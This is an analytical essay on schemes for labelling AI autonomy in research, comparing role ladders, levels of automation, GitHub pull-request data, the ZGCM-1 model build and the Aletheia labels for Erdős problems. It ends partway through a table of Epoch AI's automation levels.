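Some evidence from practice suggests that an AI's autonomy and capability can vary independently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, users must approve each action, but they can choose to approve everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 did so in over 40%. The longest uninterrupted stretches of work, measured at the 99.9th percentile, also nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. This increase was smooth, without a jump at each new model release.

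More capable models, changes in the product and changes in the tasks people gave it may still explain part of the increase. But the approval figures suggest amending Feng and colleagues' account to say that developers decide which settings to offer, and users then decide how much autonomy the agent has in a given session. The label "agent with a human approver" is therefore accurate for Claude Code's default setting but wrong for many sessions.

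A user can keep the same formal role after they stop supervising the AI, just as an inattentive driver still counts as the driver under J3016. Suppose two scientists use the level 4 literature-review agent and require it to get permission before using a dataset. One inspects every dataset, while the other clicks "approve" without reading the request. Both are approvers, because they have the same controls and the agent must wait for their permission. Feng and colleagues' definition therefore puts both projects at the same level, even though the agent effectively chooses the data in the second.

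Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open question for level 4. They also point out that an agent that needs one simple approval to make money may be about as risky as one that needs none. Researchers at Data & Society (2026), who did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, distinguish noticing failures while an agent works from auditing its work afterwards, and a user can be an approver without doing either.

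Naming the AI's role might capture the difference between the two scientists, because the AI looks more like an agent than an expert if the person adds nothing. But the rater would have to know how carefully each scientist read the requests, and their approval records would look the same.

Feng and colleagues' proposed way of measuring autonomy creates a further difficulty, because it sets an agent's level by the least help the agent needs to succeed. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5. If it fails, a user gives it the kind of help typical of level 4, such as approvals, then of level 3, and so on until it succeeds.

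Because the test measures only how much help an agent needs, the levels again depend on capability. Two agents with identical controls could receive different levels because one was better at the tasks. A poor agent could receive a low level because it needed a lot of help, even if its developer had left it to run unattended. An overseer would want to know both how much help an agent needs and how much supervision it gets.

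### Inferring autonomy from performance

In *Defining AI Agents*, a compendium of definitions and tests, Lassiter and Bent (2026) distinguish three ways of measuring autonomy. Researchers can look at the AI's role, as Morris and colleagues do, at the user's role, as Feng and colleagues do, or at the agent's task performance. Lassiter and Bent's example of the performance approach is Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's adaptation of the levels of driving automation.

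Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define five levels above level 0, where the system can act only as a person dictates. At level 1 it can do a single automated task, and a person directly oversees everything else. At level 2 it can do a range of tasks, but someone must be ready to take control. At level 3 it can do most tasks independently, with human input on critical decisions. At level 4 it can do all the tasks in certain circumstances, and people retain oversight for other circumstances. At level 5 it can do everything without oversight or control.

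Each level of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale combines a system's capability, meaning the range of tasks it can do, with its autonomy, meaning how little supervision it receives. One can increase without the other. Feng and colleagues' literature-review agent can search, read, analyse data and write a report even in the version where the user directs every step. That version would rank near the top of the scale for capability but near the bottom for autonomy.

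The mixture also makes it hard to translate between scales. Staufer and colleagues treat Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's level 3 as equivalent to Feng and colleagues' level 2, where user and agent plan and work together. But a system at Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's level 3 does most of the work and asks for input on critical decisions, which sounds at least as much like Feng and colleagues' level 3, where the agent leads and consults the user.

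Lassiter and Bent report that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, and they count Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels among these. That is a little unfair because the levels also mention oversight, but a rater who had only benchmark scores could apply only the part of each definition that concerns tasks. Better benchmarks would still not show how much oversight a system has. For example, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the DeepMind framework, proposes a taxonomy of the cognitive abilities an AGI should match, but a system could have all of them and still need permission for every action.

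Performance can indicate how much autonomy a system might be able to handle. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic contrasts this with how long Claude Code worked without stopping, which was much shorter. The two figures are not directly comparable, because METR's is the time a person would need and Anthropic's is the time the software ran. Still, Anthropic concludes that people give models less freedom than the models could handle, so a rater who inferred autonomy from capability would tend to overestimate it.

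Lassiter and Bent include a classification from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, that defines four levels without mentioning performance. The levels depend only on who decides whether an action goes ahead. At the lowest level, the system makes recommendations and a person decides whether to act on them. At the second, it proposes an action and waits for approval. At the third, it acts unless a person stops it, and at the highest, it acts entirely on its own. The classification separates the power to approve an action from the power to veto it, which Feng and colleagues' role names do not clearly do.

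## Where does one role end and the next begin?

A role label like "collaborator" has to convey who picks the question, who plans the work, who approves actions, who carries them out and who checks the results. A scale that ranks projects by such labels is right only if a project that gives AI more of one of these five responsibilities than another project does never gives it less of the others.

If a rater records each of the five facts as either "people" or "AI", there are 32 possible combinations. Eight make little sense because they give AI the final say over experiments that people run, and those people can always decline to run them. The other 24 form 276 pairs. Exactly half of these pairs have no natural order, because each project in the pair gives AI something that the other leaves to people.

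In practice, most laboratories may hand over routine work to AI first, then planning and checking, and finally approval and the choice of question. If so, a ladder would rank their projects correctly. The objection to role labels therefore depends on whether plausible projects depart from this order.

### Two projects

In Project A, chemists want a better catalyst for a known reaction. They choose five metals, limit how much of each a mixture may contain, and decide to measure success by the speed of the reaction. They load the robots, approve the whole run and go home. Overnight, an AI system picks a mixture, has the robots make and test it, analyses the result and uses it to pick the next mixture. By morning it has finished 400 experiments, and nobody has looked at any of them.

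In Project B, another laboratory gives its old data to an AI system and asks what to study next. The AI suggests that a little-known enzyme drives a liver disease, an idea that had not occurred to anyone in the laboratory, and designs an experiment to test it. The scientists decide to run the experiment. They spend three months doing it by hand, analyse the data themselves and check every step.

| | Project A | Project B |
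|---|---|---|
| Who picks the question? | People | AI |
| Who plans? | AI, within limits that people set | AI |
| Who executes? | AI, through robots | People |
| Who checks? | AI | People |
| Who may approve? | People approve the run; AI starts each experiment | People |

The AI does more of the work on the question and, arguably, the plan in Project B, but more of the execution, checking and approval in Project A. Neither project ranks higher on all five facts.

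A rater could still rank the projects by counting, which would put Project A first. But counting assumes the five facts matter equally. Someone deciding who deserves credit for a discovery would probably care most about the idea and rank Project B higher, while someone worried about a laboratory fire at night would rank Project A higher.

*Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026), a survey of AI in scientific discovery, describes real systems that resemble each project. ChemAgents, which combines a language model with a robotic chemistry platform, analysed data from 100 automated experiments to find the best composition for a five-metal catalyst. It goes further than the AI in Project A because it can also review the literature and design experiments. Google's Co-Scientist is closer to Project B. It proposed existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, and some of them worked in laboratory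 tests, but scientists guided and assessed the work throughout.

Even one of the five facts can be hard to settle. Jedlička reports that Derek Lowe, who writes a blog for *Science*, criticised the Co-Scientist paper because people contributed much more to the leukaemia work than it acknowledges, starting with framing the problem. If Lowe is right, Co-Scientist is further from Project B than it first appears.

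### Placing them on the ladders

The published schemes disagree about which project ranks higher. The placements below involve some judgment, since none of the schemes was designed with these projects in mind.

| Scheme | Project A | Project B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takahashi | Level 2: searches a range that people set | Perhaps level 4: forms hypotheses freely | B |
| Gao and colleagues | Assistant or collaborator | High for hypotheses, low for experiments, so low overall | A, or neither |
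| Qi | Tool | Collaborator, if the idea is good enough | B |
| Zheng and colleagues | Analyst | Tool or analyst | A, or neither |
| Zhang and colleagues | Collaborator or scientist | Collaborator | A, or neither |
| Zimmer and colleagues | Research associate | Consultant | A |
| Lê and colleagues | Tool by its instructions, autonomous agent by its initiative | Partner | Depends on the criterion |
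| Feng and colleagues | User is an observer | User is probably an operator | A |

Qi's classification conflicts most sharply with that of Zimmer and colleagues. Qi classes the AI in Project A as a tool because it speeds up a task that people formulated, while Zimmer and colleagues place it near the top because it moves from one experiment to the next by itself. Qi says the AI in Project B may be a collaborator because it changed the direction of the research, while Zimmer and colleagues place it near the bottom because it answered a question and stopped. Both rankings make sense for their own purposes, but a higher role in Qi's does not always mean a more independent system.

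Gao and colleagues set an agent's overall level by its lowest score. This keeps an AI with clever ideas from being rated a complete scientist, but it also means the overall level doesn't show what the AI in Project B does best.

### One scheme, two possible labels

A rater can have trouble choosing between roles even within a single scheme. Zhang and colleagues' table of representative tasks lists "automated lab execution" under collaborator and "self-driving laboratories" under scientist, and Project A fits both descriptions.

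The collaborator and scientist roles are probably meant to differ in who controls the work. A collaborator shares control with people, while a scientist works in a closed loop of planning, acting, observing and refining. On that basis, a robot that carries out a chemist's protocol is a collaborator, and a laboratory where the AI also chooses the next experiment is a scientist. The AI in Project A would be autonomous enough to count as a scientist. But the same table also expects a scientist to cover the whole workflow, from formulating the problem to writing the manuscript, and the AI in Project A does neither of those things.

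Zhang and colleagues sort benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare AI systems, even more oddly. They classify PaperBench, which tests whether an AI can replicate published machine-learning papers, under collaborator, although the result they report comes from a model that had 36 hours for the work. BrainBench goes under scientist, although it only requires the AI to pick which of two versions of an abstract gives the real result of a neuroscience study. This is probably because BrainBench concerns new findings, and novelty is one of the three dimensions behind the labels.

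### Does a continuum help?

Jedlička divides scientific AI into specialised systems such as AlphaFold, assistants that respond to requests, agents that break a large objective into steps and pursue them, and hybrid systems that add robots. Jedlička calls these categories "heuristic and not mutually exclusive" and describes the boundary between assistants and agents as increasingly "porous". ChatGPT Deep Research, for example, is listed both as an assistant and among the so-called assistants that already behave partly like agents. Jedlička concludes that assistants and agents are best understood as points on a continuum of increasing autonomy.

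One complaint about role labels is that nobody can say exactly where "assistant" stops, but many useful words have no exact boundary. No exact height makes a person tall, yet people can still line up by height. If research systems differed only in how long they worked between requests, a deep research product would fall somewhere between a chatbot that answers in seconds and an agent that works for days, and the exact point where "agent" began would hardly matter.

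Projects A and B present a different problem, because neither is a borderline case. Comparing them is like asking whether a tall, thin person is bigger than a short, heavy one. Replacing "small", "medium" and "large" with a continuous scale would not answer the question, because someone would still have to decide how much height counts against weight. Likewise, a continuum from assistant to agent needs a rule for weighing a night of unattended experiments against an original hypothesis, and Jedlička does not offer one.

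Jedlička's own categories have this problem. The AI in Project A could be classed as a specialised system, because it optimises the answer to one narrow problem, or as a hybrid system, because it controls robots. These categories are at opposite ends of a typology that is supposed to reflect increasing autonomy. Jedlička acknowledges that hybrid systems could count as a kind of agent, but separates them because they act in the physical world. That is a good reason to monitor them, but a system that controls robots is not necessarily more autonomous.

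A continuum therefore keeps the role labels usable for systems that differ mainly in one respect. For systems that differ in several, it replaces the problem of drawing boundaries with that of deciding how much each difference counts. Anyone who needs a yes-or-no decision still has to pick a cut-off.

### The older dispute over levels of automation

Engineers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, debated the same question for decades with aircraft, military vehicles and power stations. Many of the field's "levels of automation" derive from Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of 1978.

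Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, presented levels as an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. Their model gave separate levels to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, rather than one level to the whole system. A designer could use it to describe something like Project B, where the machine does a lot of the analysis and none of the physical work.

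The best-known criticism of levels of autonomy is *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), by a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense. The task force had reviewed many military-funded studies of these levels, and its co-chairs called the studies "counter-productive". In their view, levels drew attention to the computer rather than to how the computer and its operator work together. Levels also wrongly implied that designers could build a vehicle to operate at one level for a whole mission. A mission involves many functions, often several at once, and the division of work between person and machine can differ for each function and change over time.

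The Defense Science Board's task force described Sheridan's original levels as a vocabulary for what person and machine are doing at a given moment, and criticized later users, rather than Sheridan, for turning them into a roadmap for development. It argued that this led to brittle designs that needed extra staff and adapted badly to new missions.

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, supported the board and objected outright to the ordering of levels, which "aren't consistently ordinal" because it is not always clear which of two actions is higher on the scale. They also separated a machine's self-sufficiency from its self-directedness, which is roughly the distinction between capability and autonomy. NASA, for example, let its early Mars rovers do less by themselves than they could, because a failure would have been so serious. Even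 if the AI were equally capable in Projects A and B, it would not be obvious in which project it had more freedom.

David Kaber, an engineer who had helped develop levels of automation, defended them in a 2018 journal article published with replies from other specialists. Kaber conceded that experiments on levels had given inconsistent results, but thought the remedy was more detail. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, uses the SAE driving levels as an example and proposes adding an account of how each level affects the driver's performance, workload and awareness of the situation, both in normal driving and when something goes wrong.

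Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), replied that adding detail would not fix levels-of-automation models. They had spent years testing automation in realistic simulators and had found that such models predicted little. An earlier review had pooled 18 experiments and found consistent effects of automation on performance, but only four of the 18 included people other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning combined those four with their own study of licensed nuclear operators. The rank correlation between the degree of automation and routine performance on the main task, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0 in three of the five studies, about −0.8 in one and 1 in the other.

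There are only five studies, and a result of zero may only mean that an experiment was too small to detect a difference. Jamieson and Skraaning also had doubts about the ranking method, which they borrowed from the review. Still, the evidence is good enough to show that nobody should rely on levels to predict how professionals will perform. It is less relevant to role labels in research, because people rarely use a word like "collaborator" to predict how well a scientist will work.

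Jamieson and Skraaning also cite a more relevant example, from airlines. A report for the US aviation regulator found that several airlines had begun with a policy that defined levels of automation. After using it for training and in flight, they concluded that it "assumed a linear hierarchy that does not exist". Pilots can turn on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently, and the possible combinations do not form a single order from less to more automation. Projects A and B present the same difficulty. The airlines dropped the rigid levels and let pilots choose whichever combination suited the situation.

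Similarly, at a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, a software architect from the oil services company Schlumberger went through two sets of levels and asked whether anyone found the concept useful, and nobody did.

### What the defenders kept

Jamieson and Skraaning report that Kaber defended levels as "handy" and said human factors researchers have nothing better to offer designers. Jamieson and Skraaning rejected the second point, arguing that the lack of a replacement does not make a bad theory good. Their objection is fair if the theory is supposed to make predictions, but less convincing if levels are only supposed to help people start thinking, since a rough classification can be useful for that even when parts of it are wrong.

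Most of the defenders came close to this position. In Kaber's summary of the replies, Mica Endsley found levels useful but wanted a model that covered more of the factors in a design, and Christopher Wickens, who helped develop the 2000 model, thought that levels needed refining. Mary Cummings, by contrast, saw no use for them in design beyond classifying systems. Kaber then proposed using the traditional levels mainly at the concept stage, when designers list feasible ways to divide the work and estimate the likely results of each. For detailed design, Kaber combined a more descriptive version of levels with several other methods, including an analysis of how people and machines coordinate.

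Sheridan was more sceptical that any method would settle such decisions. In a reply quoted in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he suggested that a science of dividing work between people and automation "may be an unachievable objective", and that designing large systems would remain mostly a matter of experience, art, and trial and error.

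Role labels can be useful in research, but only in a limited way. A laboratory director considering buying an AI system can sensibly start by asking whether the group wants an assistant or an agent, because the answer will rule out many products. The label will not help much when the director then has to decide who approves the experiments and who checks the data.

Abandoning labels altogether would also have a drawback. Jamieson and Skraaning considered using a separate hierarchy for each function, but warned that this could produce only descriptions of unique situations, with no general lessons for designers. A survey that described research projects in that much detail would lose the easy comparisons that make ladders useful.

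### Labelling the task instead of the model

Zhang and colleagues offer the best defense of role labels by applying theirs to "system-task configurations" rather than to models. This answers the Defense Science Board's complaint about giving a vehicle one level for a whole mission, because a rater can relabel a system when its task changes. A ladder also works better when the task is narrower. For a task like "choosing the next mixture to test", the five facts are unlikely to indicate different levels of independence, so raters should find it fairly easy to agree on how independently the AI does it.

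But Projects A and B are already configurations of this kind, each with a definite system, task and division of work, and the schemes still rank them differently. Dividing the projects into smaller tasks would help, but it would also produce several labels for each project. Anyone who wanted to describe a whole project in one word would have to combine those labels and again decide how much each one counts.

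An AI's work does not always become harder to check as its role rises, although Zhang and colleagues also expect it to. In Project A, the chemists could test the main claim in the morning by remaking the best mixture and measuring it. Checking the hypothesis in Project B took three months, although the AI had less freedom to act.

A rater also has to decide where a task begins and ends. If the task in Project A is to find which mixture of five given metals makes the reaction run fastest, the AI does nearly all of it. If the task is to find a better catalyst for the reaction, people did an important part by choosing the metals and the measure of success. This choice may sometimes be the only difference between "automated lab execution" and "self-driving laboratories". A rater could classify a system with the same robots, software and permissions as a collaborator or a scientist, depending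 on how broadly they define the task.

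## What happens when role labels are applied to real projects?

Projects A and B are imaginary, and real projects might be easier to label. In 2026, researchers published labels for code changes made with AI agents, for the development of a language model, and for a group of mathematical results. In each case, they gave enough detail for outsiders to see how the labels worked.

### Code changes

Programmers who want to change shared software usually open a pull request, a proposal that others can review before someone merges it into the main code. GitHub, which hosts much open-source software, logs each step. Chung and Hassan (2026) used these logs in *Collaborator or Assistant?* to classify five AI coding tools. They started with 33,600 pull requests and kept the 29,585 that had a recorded commit (a saved change to the code) and a final outcome.

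The coding rule depends only on which account made the first commit and which carried out the merge. An account counts as an agent if GitHub marks it as a bot or if its name contains a string such as "copilot" or "claude". Every other account counts as human. A tool is a "collaborator" if agents made the first commit in more than 90% of its pull requests, and an "assistant" if people did so in at least 90%.

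| Tool | Pull requests | Label | What usually happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 2,862 | Collaborator | 90.3% went to review |
| Devin | 4,229 | Collaborator | 52.2% went to review |
| Cursor | 1,299 | Collaborator | 51.3% went to review; 34.6% skipped it |
| Claude Code | 338 | Assistant | 37.6% skipped review |
| OpenAI's tools | 20,857 | Assistant | 76.5% skipped review |

No tool came close to the threshold. Agents made the first commit in at least 96% of pull requests for every tool labeled a collaborator, and people did so in at least 95.6% for every tool labeled an assistant. The rule is also mechanical, so anyone who applies it to the same data will get the same labels.

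The labels may not show which tools take the initiative. Chung and Hassan describe a collaborator as a tool that does so, but the first commit does not show who set the task. If a programmer asks Devin to fix a particular bug, Devin still counts as the initiator. An agent that commits under its user's account counts as a person, even if it wrote every line. Some of the gap between the tools may therefore come from which accounts they commit under. Chung and Hassan found almost the same gap within 34 repositories that used both kinds of tool, but differences in account use would affect that comparison too.

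Claude Code fitted the role labels worst. Judged by its first commits, it is an assistant, but its pull requests skipped review about as often as Cursor's and half as often as those from OpenAI's tools. Chung and Hassan call this a split profile and treat it as tentative because they had only 338 cases. Zimmer and colleagues class Claude Code as a "collaborator".

### Who approved the merge?

Human accounts made nearly all the merges, whatever the tool's label. Bots made 54, or 0.24% of the total, and most of these bots were general automation accounts rather than coding agents. In 33 of the 54 cases, a person had finished reviewing the change before the bot merged it, so the bot only carried out a human decision.

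The other 21 merges had no recorded review. Someone may have told GitHub to merge the change once it passed its tests, someone may have waived the usual rules, or software may have made the decision alone. The log looks the same in each case, so Chung and Hassan treat 21 as the maximum number that AI could have authorized by itself, and suspect that the true number is lower.

Far more often, a person merged a change without any recorded review. This happened with roughly three-quarters of the pull requests from OpenAI's tools, which are labeled "assistants". A manager who watched "collaborators" closely and left "assistants" alone would have concentrated on the tools whose work already got the most recorded review.

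The tools may not be the cause, since some repositories require a review before every merge and others do not. Within the 34 repositories that used both kinds of tool, human approval was more common for assistants (59.6%) than for collaborators (49.7%). A missing review also doesn't prove that nobody read the code, since a programmer may have checked it before opening the pull request. A recorded review could have been anything from a careful reading to a 30-second glance.

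The data have other limits. More than 90% of the pull requests date from April to September 2025, and agents have changed a lot since then. Chung and Hassan also had to drop 42% of Copilot's pull requests, mostly because the data collection stopped after 30 events and missed how they ended. The changes that people argued over longest are therefore probably underrepresented.

Software work is a partial stand-in for research. Pull requests cover much of the execution in AI research, but they do not show who chose the question or decided what the results meant. Merging is also a weaker kind of authorization than approving a large training run, because a team can usually reverse a bad merge but cannot recover the computing time spent on a bad run. But software is unusually well documented, so if readers cannot tell from GitHub's logs who decided to merge a change, they probably cannot tell from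 the methods section of a biology paper who decided to run an experiment.

### Building a language model

In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a team led by Jiyan He at the Zhongguancun Academy and the Zhongguancun Institute of Artificial Intelligence describes how it built a small language model with AI agents helping at every stage. Nine core contributors each rated the agents' autonomy in 11 kinds of task.

At level 1 (L1), people do the work and AI helps with individual steps. At L2, AI follows procedures people specify. At L3, it adapts routine work but needs approval for consequential decisions. At L4, it plans, carries out and revises the work within objectives people set, and at L5 it also identifies the objectives. The team wrote separate criteria for every task at every level.

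After the ratings, the team agreed on one level for each task. The table shows how many contributors chose each level.

| Task | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 | Agreed level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | L3 |
| Data acquisition | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | L3 |
| Synthetic data generation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | L3 |
| Model architecture design | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | L2 |
| Learning algorithm design | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | L2 |
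| Experimentation and monitoring | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 1 | L4 |
| Operator design (low-level computing routines) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 | L3 |
| Training and inference framework design | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | L3 |
| Resource platform management | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 0 | L3 |
| Model evaluation | 1 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 0 | L3 |
| Deployment engineering | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 | L4 |

The contrast between operating and designing is fairly convincing. None of the nine raters put architecture or algorithm design above L3, while eight put experimentation at L4 or higher. He et al. conclude that autonomy is better described task by task than with a single level for the whole workflow. A label like "L3 project" would be about right on average, but it would overstate the agents' part in designing the model and understate their part in running the experiments.

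The contributors agreed less about the exact levels. *ZGCM-1* does not report a measure of agreement but prints every rating, so agreement can be calculated. Two contributors rating the same task chose the same level 53% of the time. Fleiss' kappa is about 0.31, compared with 0.64 for the three researchers who scored AutoGen applications from their code. Kappa is a strict measure here because it counts a one-level difference as complete disagreement, and pairs of contributors were within one level of each other 88% of the time.

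Some larger differences are hard to dismiss, though. Seven contributors rated model evaluation L4, meaning that AI designs additional tests and investigates the model's weaknesses itself. Another rated it L1, meaning that people choose the tests, design the procedure and inspect the results. That contributor also gave unusually low ratings to data acquisition and deployment, but excluding all of that person's ratings raises exact agreement only to 58%.

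The raters may have been thinking about different parts of the same task. The team's main diagnostic test runs automatically in two or three minutes, which suggests a lot of autonomy, but people had to settle disagreements about the test questions and approve important changes because AI working alone could repeat its earlier mistakes. The exercise's purpose, to assess how much responsibility agents "can assume", may have added to the confusion, because a contributor could take this to mean either what the agents were able to do or what the team let them do.

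He's team describes the agreed levels as consensus judgments informed by the ratings. In four tasks, including model evaluation, the team settled on L3 although most contributors had chosen L4. The more cautious level could be sensible, but someone who saw only the final levels would not know that most raters had chosen a higher one.

All nine raters judged their own project, and He and colleagues call the results contributor judgments rather than standardized measurements. These judgments are still the most useful evidence here about agreement, because several people who knew the work well used the same written criteria.

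### Mathematical results

Mathematics should suit role labels, because a project often ends in one clear result and there may be a full record of the conversation with the AI. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) proposed a labelling scheme and tried it on results from Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent that writes, checks and revises proofs. They were concerned about hype from both AI companies and mathematicians, who can gain publicity by exaggerating what AI contributed.

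Each label has a letter for autonomy and a number for significance. H means humans produced the core mathematics and AI's part was minor. C means humans and AI both contributed something essential. A means AI produced the core mathematics without essential human intervention. The numbers run from 0, for negligible novelty, to 4, for a landmark such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Level 2 covers almost everything a research journal would publish, and level 3 is for work in the five leading journals.

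Unlike Gao and colleagues' biomedical levels, the letters do not depend on how original the ideas are, so whether a result is labeled fully autonomous or mostly human does not show whether it is trivial or great.

| Result | Label | What AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas for eigenweights, constants that arise in geometry | A2 | Found the complete solution | Asked the questions; wrote the paper |
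| Bounds on independent sets, used to model gases | C2 | Outlined a strategy with the crucial ideas | Worked out the proofs |
| Generalization of a problem posed by Paul Erdős | C2 | Solved the original problem; suggested a generalization | Generalized it further; proved the result |
| Speed of an algorithm for robust decision-making | H2 | Improved an important bound | Did the rest of the work |

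The two C2 papers divide the work in nearly opposite ways. In the paper on independent sets, AI provided the overall plan and people filled in the details. In the other, AI solved a specific problem and people generalized the result. The label "collaboration" fits both papers but does not show who set the direction. The difference is obvious from the short cards that Feng, Trinh and colleagues published for each paper, which list the main exchanges between the people and the AI.

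The H2 label is debatable. Feng, Trinh and colleagues justify it by saying that AI's contributions were a small part of the paper and that the human authors could have supplied them. But they also report that Aletheia's bound was the best that any person or AI had found, and that the final paper uses it. They may have reasoned that a weaker human bound was already good enough for the intended application. Another rater could reasonably call the AI's contribution essential because its bound beat all the others, and choose C.

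The letter A does not mean that AI chose the problem, since people asked for the eigenweights in three successive requests. In April 2026, two months after the first A labels, *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* applied a stricter standard and found no generally accepted case of an AI making a mathematical discovery on its own outside narrow computational searches. One of the paper's notions of autonomous discovery is an AI making discoveries that the AI itself finds interesting and important.

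### A label that changed

The mathematician Thomas Bloom built a website to track the many unsolved problems left by Paul Erdős. In December 2025, the DeepMind team gave Aletheia the 700 problems that the site listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) reports that Aletheia returned 212 answers that its own checker rated potentially correct. Human reviewers were able to judge 200 of these and found 137 seriously flawed, 50 correct only under a reading that Erdős had not intended, and 13 meaningfully correct.

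The team sorted the 13 problems by whether Aletheia had solved the whole problem, solved part of it, rediscovered a known solution or located one in the literature. In January 2026 the team listed problem 935 as a partial solution and one of five new results. A February version of *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* moved 935 to the rediscoveries, because someone had found an earlier solution, and reduced the number of new results to four. But the text still named all five problems and gave 935 the label A0. By March the team had corrected the list of new results, but 935 was still labeled A0.

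The A0 label may be a leftover, since none of the other three rediscoveries has a label. It is also defensible, because an earlier solution in the literature does not change how Aletheia worked. The team checked Aletheia's reasoning logs to make sure that the agent had not copied the rediscovered solutions directly, but it raises the possibility that the model absorbed a solution during training and reproduced it without any sign in the log. In that case, the core mathematics would be somebody else's, so the label should not be A.

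The label applied to Problem 333 didn't last as long. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), Kevin Barreto and Liam Price used GPT-5.2 to produce a proof, which Barreto posted on Christmas morning as the first fully autonomous AI solution to an Erdős problem that people had not already solved. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved the problem in a 1977 paper.

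The DeepMind study also shows how much a label depends on what it covers. Its title calls the project "semi-autonomous" because people had to sift the answers. Feng, Trinh and colleagues rate the individual solutions A, however, because people corrected only minor inaccuracies in them. Both descriptions are fair, but someone who saw only the A would not learn that people had rejected most of the other answers.

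### Public records and newer results

The mathematician Terence Tao started a public wiki that tracks AI contributions to Erdős problems. Based on the wiki, *Scientific American*, as quoted by Human Progress, estimated that AI had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column, mostly by finding existing solutions. In at least two cases, a model had written an original proof with little human input. Feng, Trinh and colleagues counted eight complete and three partial autonomous solutions across all AI systems by late January 2026. Barreto, a coauthor who helped obtain four of the eight, stresses that those four closely follow earlier human arguments.

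Epoch AI (2026), a research group, keeps a different kind of record for 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. The record includes every solution, whether or not AI was involved, and listed 17 solved problems by the autumn. For solutions from Epoch AI's own attempts, it gives the model and the date, and links to the proof and the full transcript where these are public. Readers who doubt that a model worked alone can consult the transcript if it is available.

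The DeepMind scheme's significance scale has had to cover much greater results than its first examples. In March 2026, Feng, Trinh and colleagues knew of no autonomous result close to level 3. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The mathematician Tim Gowers said a human paper with this result would have deserved acceptance by the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the five journals that define level 3. In November, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which would surely be level 4.

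The letters are harder to assign. The original unit distance paper lists only "OpenAI" as its author. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports the same of the 722 manuscripts that the company released in October. Alpöge found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis "working with Claude". People may have guided a model even when no human is named, but a rater going by the credits alone would probably choose A for OpenAI's results and C for Alpöge's. When OpenAI submitted answers to FirstProof, a set of ten research problems that mathematicians released in February, it acknowledged human guidance but did not disclose what it was.

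Nobody has reported how well independent raters agree on the labels H, C and A. Feng, Trinh and colleagues labelled their own results. They asked outside experts only whether Aletheia's six FirstProof proofs were correct, and the experts were unanimous on five and split five to two on the other. Chung and Hassan did not test agreement on their labels either. They checked their sorting of accounts into bots and people against GitHub's records and found errors in 0.36% of cases. Their rule therefore identifies bots well, but the check does not show whether programmers would call the same tools collaborators.

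## How do AI companies measure how much of their research AI does?

The ZGCM-1 team rated its agents task by task because a single level for the whole project would have hidden large differences between tasks. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on their own research, using parts of a similar proposal from Epoch AI. The two companies' percentages measure different things, though they look alike.

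### A list of research tasks

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026) takes its name from O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs and the tasks they involve. Economists use O\*NET to estimate how AI might affect the economy, but its tasks are too broad to show how much of AI research and development (R&D) is done by AI. The closest job to a researcher at an AI company is "Computer and Information Research Scientists". The first task listed for that job is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which covers almost everything an AI engineer does.

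Epoch AI's researchers wrote their own list of over sixty tasks, drawing on earlier literature and brainstorming. They worried that forecasters extrapolate whatever is easiest to measure. Some forecasters extend trends in computing power, but then have to guess how much of it would match a top researcher. Others extend METR's estimates of how long a task AI can complete, but the tests behind those estimates leave out much of the job, such as coordinating five projects at once with no clear criterion for success. With a list of tasks, someone who sees a benchmark score rise can work out which parts of the job the improvement covers.

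The list has six categories: deciding what to work on, designing experiments and systems, building code and datasets, running training and other jobs, analysing results, and communicating them. Each has subcategories. "Run", for example, consists of monitoring runs, keeping the hardware working, and keeping models available to users. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI might automate its parts at very different times. It also divided tasks that need "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, more finely because people disagree about taste.

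They then gave each task a rating, or automation level, for how much they thought current AI automated it.

| Level | Name | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Nothing | Everything |
| 1 | Marginal | Helps occasionally, for example by looking something up or polishing a write-up | Work much as they did before |
| 2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drive the work; review everything |
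| 3 | Collaborates | Does large chunks | Direct closely; make decisions; join the pieces together |
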